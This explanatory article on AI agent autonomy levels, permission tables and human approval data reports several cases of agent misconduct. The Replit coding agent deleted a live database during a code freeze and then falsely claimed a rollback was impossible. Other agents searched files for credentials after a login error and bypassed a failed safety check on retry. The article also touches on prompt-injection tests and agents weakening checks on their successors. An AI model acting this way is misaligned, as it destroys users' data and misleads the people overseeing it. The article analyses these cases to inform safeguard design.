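| 3 | Consultant: gives direction when the agent asks | Reads outside sources but cannot change them | Acts under supervision |
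| 4 | Approver: approves consequential actions | Makes changes that are cheap to undo | Pursues a goal within set limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Observer: watches and can step in | Makes changes that are costly to undo | Acts within a policy, without routine supervision |

The columns measure different things, so the levels in a row are not equivalent. A "level 4 agent" asks before consequential actions on the first scale, but on the third it may take them without asking.

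The user's role alone is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. Safin and Balta compare an agent that scans new laws and posts summaries with one that files contracts. A user might only observe both agents, but a bad summary does much less harm than a bad filing. They also point out that a user's approval does not make an action any easier to undo.

Deciding whether someone can undo an action still takes judgement. Safin and Balta rate an agent that emails documents to departments at level 4 for reach, because a department that gets the wrong document can correct the error. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable, because reversibility depends on who receives the email as well as on the tool that sends it.

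Safin and Balta then describe six ways to move a system along their scales. Three change how much people are involved:

- *Checkpoints* stop the work at fixed steps until a person has reviewed it.
- *Escalation* sends a case to a person when the agent is unsure.
- *Delegation* gives part of the job to another agent instead of a person.

The other three change the agent's reach:

- *Provisioning* adds or removes tools.
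- *Fencing* makes a tool reject requests outside set bounds.
- *Staging* holds a change as a draft until someone confirms it.

Fencing is especially useful because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Escalation is weaker because it depends on the agent detecting its own likely mistakes. The document system began with a checkpoint before each email. As its accuracy improved, the designers dropped the checkpoint and sent only low-confidence cases to a person, so mistakes the system makes with high confidence now go out unreviewed.

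Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, apply their scale to two systems the company uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can work at level 4, but the company limits it to level 3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret oil-field reports. It could act at level 3 but may only advise, because equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is down a well.

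Separating capability from permission is a good safeguard against giving a system more freedom just because it has become more capable. But the capability levels describe planning and tool use, not how often the agent is wrong. Permission level 3 also covers both actions that need approval and reversible actions that do not, so a record of the system still has to specify which applies.

A single score for a whole agent can hide its most dangerous action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve features from 1 to 3, with 3 the highest risk, including reversibility and how many people an error could affect. An agent that scores 3 for reversibility and 1 for everything else looks safe on average, at about 1.2. The framework therefore puts any agent with even one 3 in the highest risk tier. This is prudent, but it doesn't identify which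 of the agent's actions need human involvement.

### How a coding agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. Users describe the software they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

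The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when queries came back empty. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

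The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, while his own post, which LatestLY quotes, says that the rollback worked. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model. The agent still had access to the live database, and nothing between the two enforced the freeze. Lemkin had asked the agent to get his approval for every change, but he had no way to block changes he hadn't approved. He then relied on the agent that had made the mistake to tell him whether he could undo it.

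Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began separating the database developers experiment on from the one that holds live data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

Replit's current documentation describes much stronger limits. The agent cannot modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets her test them on a copy, and applies them only after she approves. If she removes a whole live database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days afterward.

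These limits would have blocked the direct deletion, but the agent can still remove a column from the development database, and publishing will then remove it from the live one if the user approves without noticing the warning. The limits cover only the live databases that Replit manages, so anyone who connects an app to an outside database has to restrict the agent's access to it themselves.

### A permission table for a coding agent

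Replit now gives its agent different permissions for different actions, and any team could do the same for a coding agent. The table lists four actions with levels from the ten-level scale. *Version control* is software that keeps earlier versions of every file, *deploying* means releasing new code to users, and *production data* is the live data that a business depends on.

| Action | Level | Bound | Way back |
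|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 8: acts, and the user can look up what it read | The project folder only, with no passwords or customer records | None |
| Editing a version-controlled branch | 7: acts, then shows the changes | Its own branch, with no power to delete branches or erase their history | Restore an earlier version |
| Deploying | 5: acts after a person approves | One tested version at a time, to 1% of users first | Return to the previous version automatically if errors rise |
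| Deleting production data | 4: recommends, and a person deletes | The agent has no account that can delete live data | Keep deleted data for 30 days, plus a backup that someone has tested |

To justify these levels, a team can estimate what each action costs when nobody reviews it. As before, *p* is the chance that an action is wrong. Let *u* be the chance that someone undoes a wrong action in time. *K* is the cost of undoing it and *L* is the loss if nobody does. The average cost per action is then

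*p*[*uK* + (1 − *u*)*L*]

With invented figures, and before adding any of the protections in the last row of the table, this gives:

| Action | *p* | *u* | *K* | *L* | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 1 in 100 | 0% | – | $1 | $0.01 |
| Editing a branch | 1 in 20 | 99% | $10 | $500 | $0.75 |
| Deploying | 1 in 50 | 95% | $500 | $50,000 | $60 |
| Deleting production data | 1 in 100 | 50% | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,025 |

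The agent makes the most mistakes when editing, but these are cheap to fix. Mistakes in forty edits cost about $30 on average, or $0.75 per edit, so a $2 review of each edit would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every mistake. A single $10 review of the finished branch that catches 60% of the mistakes would save about $18, or $8 after paying for the review.

For deployments, by contrast, a careful review might cost $20 but would prevent about $36 of harm per release on average if the reviewer catches 60% of bad releases. Releasing to 1% of users first should reduce the harm further, because a fault that shows up quickly never reaches most users.

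For deletion, keeping data recoverable reduces the average cost more than adding a reviewer does. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong deletions would cut the average cost from $5,025 to about $500. Keeping deleted data recoverable, so that *u* rises from 50% to 99%, would cut it to about $150, and doing both would cut it to about $15. A team should still keep the reviewer, because a backup can fail and some data, such as records a court has ordered a company to keep, may be worth far more than $1,000,000.

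Reading looks harmless in the figures because they are based on the assumption that the file contains no secrets. Once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, and the password can let the agent take actions that the table rules out. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that met a login error and began searching files for other credentials. Limiting what an agent can read therefore also protects the live data in the last row.

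Existing automation can also give an agent permissions that nobody meant to grant. Many teams deploy a branch automatically whenever someone changes it, so permission to edit that branch is also permission to deploy it, much as making a Patriot launcher ready was permission to fire.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has similar limits in its automatic mode. It can read files and edit them inside the project without approval. By default, it blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and commands that overwrite a project's shared history.

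### What users approve

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change unless they had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

The important measure of human review is how many bad requests people refuse, which Anthropic tested with planted errors. A 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that many were safe.

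The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 89%. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

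| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Critics of routine approval had predicted this decline. The group tested was far larger than those in the laboratory studies of pilots and students.

The breakdown also shows that these reviewers would add little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the reviewers caught only six of them (5%). Using both would have reduced the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. The reviewers did better on the commands that the check blocked, catching about 15%, so they and the check tended to miss the same ones.

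The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful if a mistake could have destroyed their own work. Anthropic also makes the product that came out ahead. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what users wanted, the check missed 17%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out, but notes that missing 11% of dangerous commands is still a serious weakness.

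He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 such attacks, each tried ten times, and none succeeded against its newest models with the check on. By the 3 / *n* rule, the true success rate is below about 0.4% if all 720 attempts count as independent, or below about 4% if each attack counts only once. The attacks were tuned to an older model, so an attacker who studied the current one might do better.

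In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.)

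Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not show that users interrupt at the right time. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Nobody has published how many harmful actions these users prevented.

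Agents also stop themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops, while only 11% were to ask for approval.

Users seem to engage much more with plans than with single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than caught errors, but they show that people are willing to say no when the question is about what they want. The agent still needs limits while it carries out an approved plan.

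### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They think the risk to people rises as they hand over more control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. This is a strong argument against giving an agent broad powers and no supervisor, but it helps less in choosing between lower levels of autonomy. In Anthropic's experiment, replacing a person's approval with an automated check stopped more of the dangerous commands, so one step towards autonomy reduced one kind of risk. But a person could still stop the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues object to removing that person.

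Anthropic argues that requiring people to review every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people should instead be able to step in when it matters. The evidence on repeated requests supports most of this, but review does offer some protection. Testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, and reviewers may give more attention to a rare, clearly explained request to delete something than to the fiftieth request of the day. Anthropic also gains commercially when its agents work without interruption.

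Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn about AI replacing human review at AI companies, where agents increasingly write the code and other AI systems check it. If the two share a flaw, both can miss the same error, and an agent pursuing the wrong goal could weaken the checks on its successors. The researchers call for companies to report how much review and decision-making they have handed over to AI. Regulators would then know how much depends on these checks, though reporting would not make the checks more reliable.

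A middle proposal is to require human approval at a few defined points and give agents more freedom if they perform well. Singapore's official guidance on agents, for example, lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. This approach fits the permission table well and uses people's attention where it matters most.

An agent can earn the freedom to act alone through its track record only for actions it takes often. By the 3 / *n* rule, it needs about 3,000 deployments in a row without a failure to show that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. At ten a day, that takes 300 days, and the count starts again if the developer replaces the underlying model. Deleting production data should be rare, so no team will ever collect enough cases to judge the agent this way. Teams have to rely instead on restricting the agent's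 access and being able to restore the data.

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the company's draft code requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic's engineers describe the kind of workaround such a rule should prevent. After a deployment failed a safety check, the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check.

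The rule is sensible because many harmful actions start as attempts to finish a job. But an agent that stops at every obstacle is less useful, and some obstacles are only faults that the user would want it to get past. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a well-trained model may fail to recognise that a rule applies, so the code can supplement technical limits but not replace them.

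### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some safety functions in critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
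- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

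Article 14 does not usually cover an ordinary coding agent, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. It would normally cover an agent that rejects job applicants. The permission table would help that agent's provider show who can stop each action, but it would not show that those people notice errors in time.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Replit's customers needed protection well before any of these dates, and the company provided it by removing the agent's access to live data.
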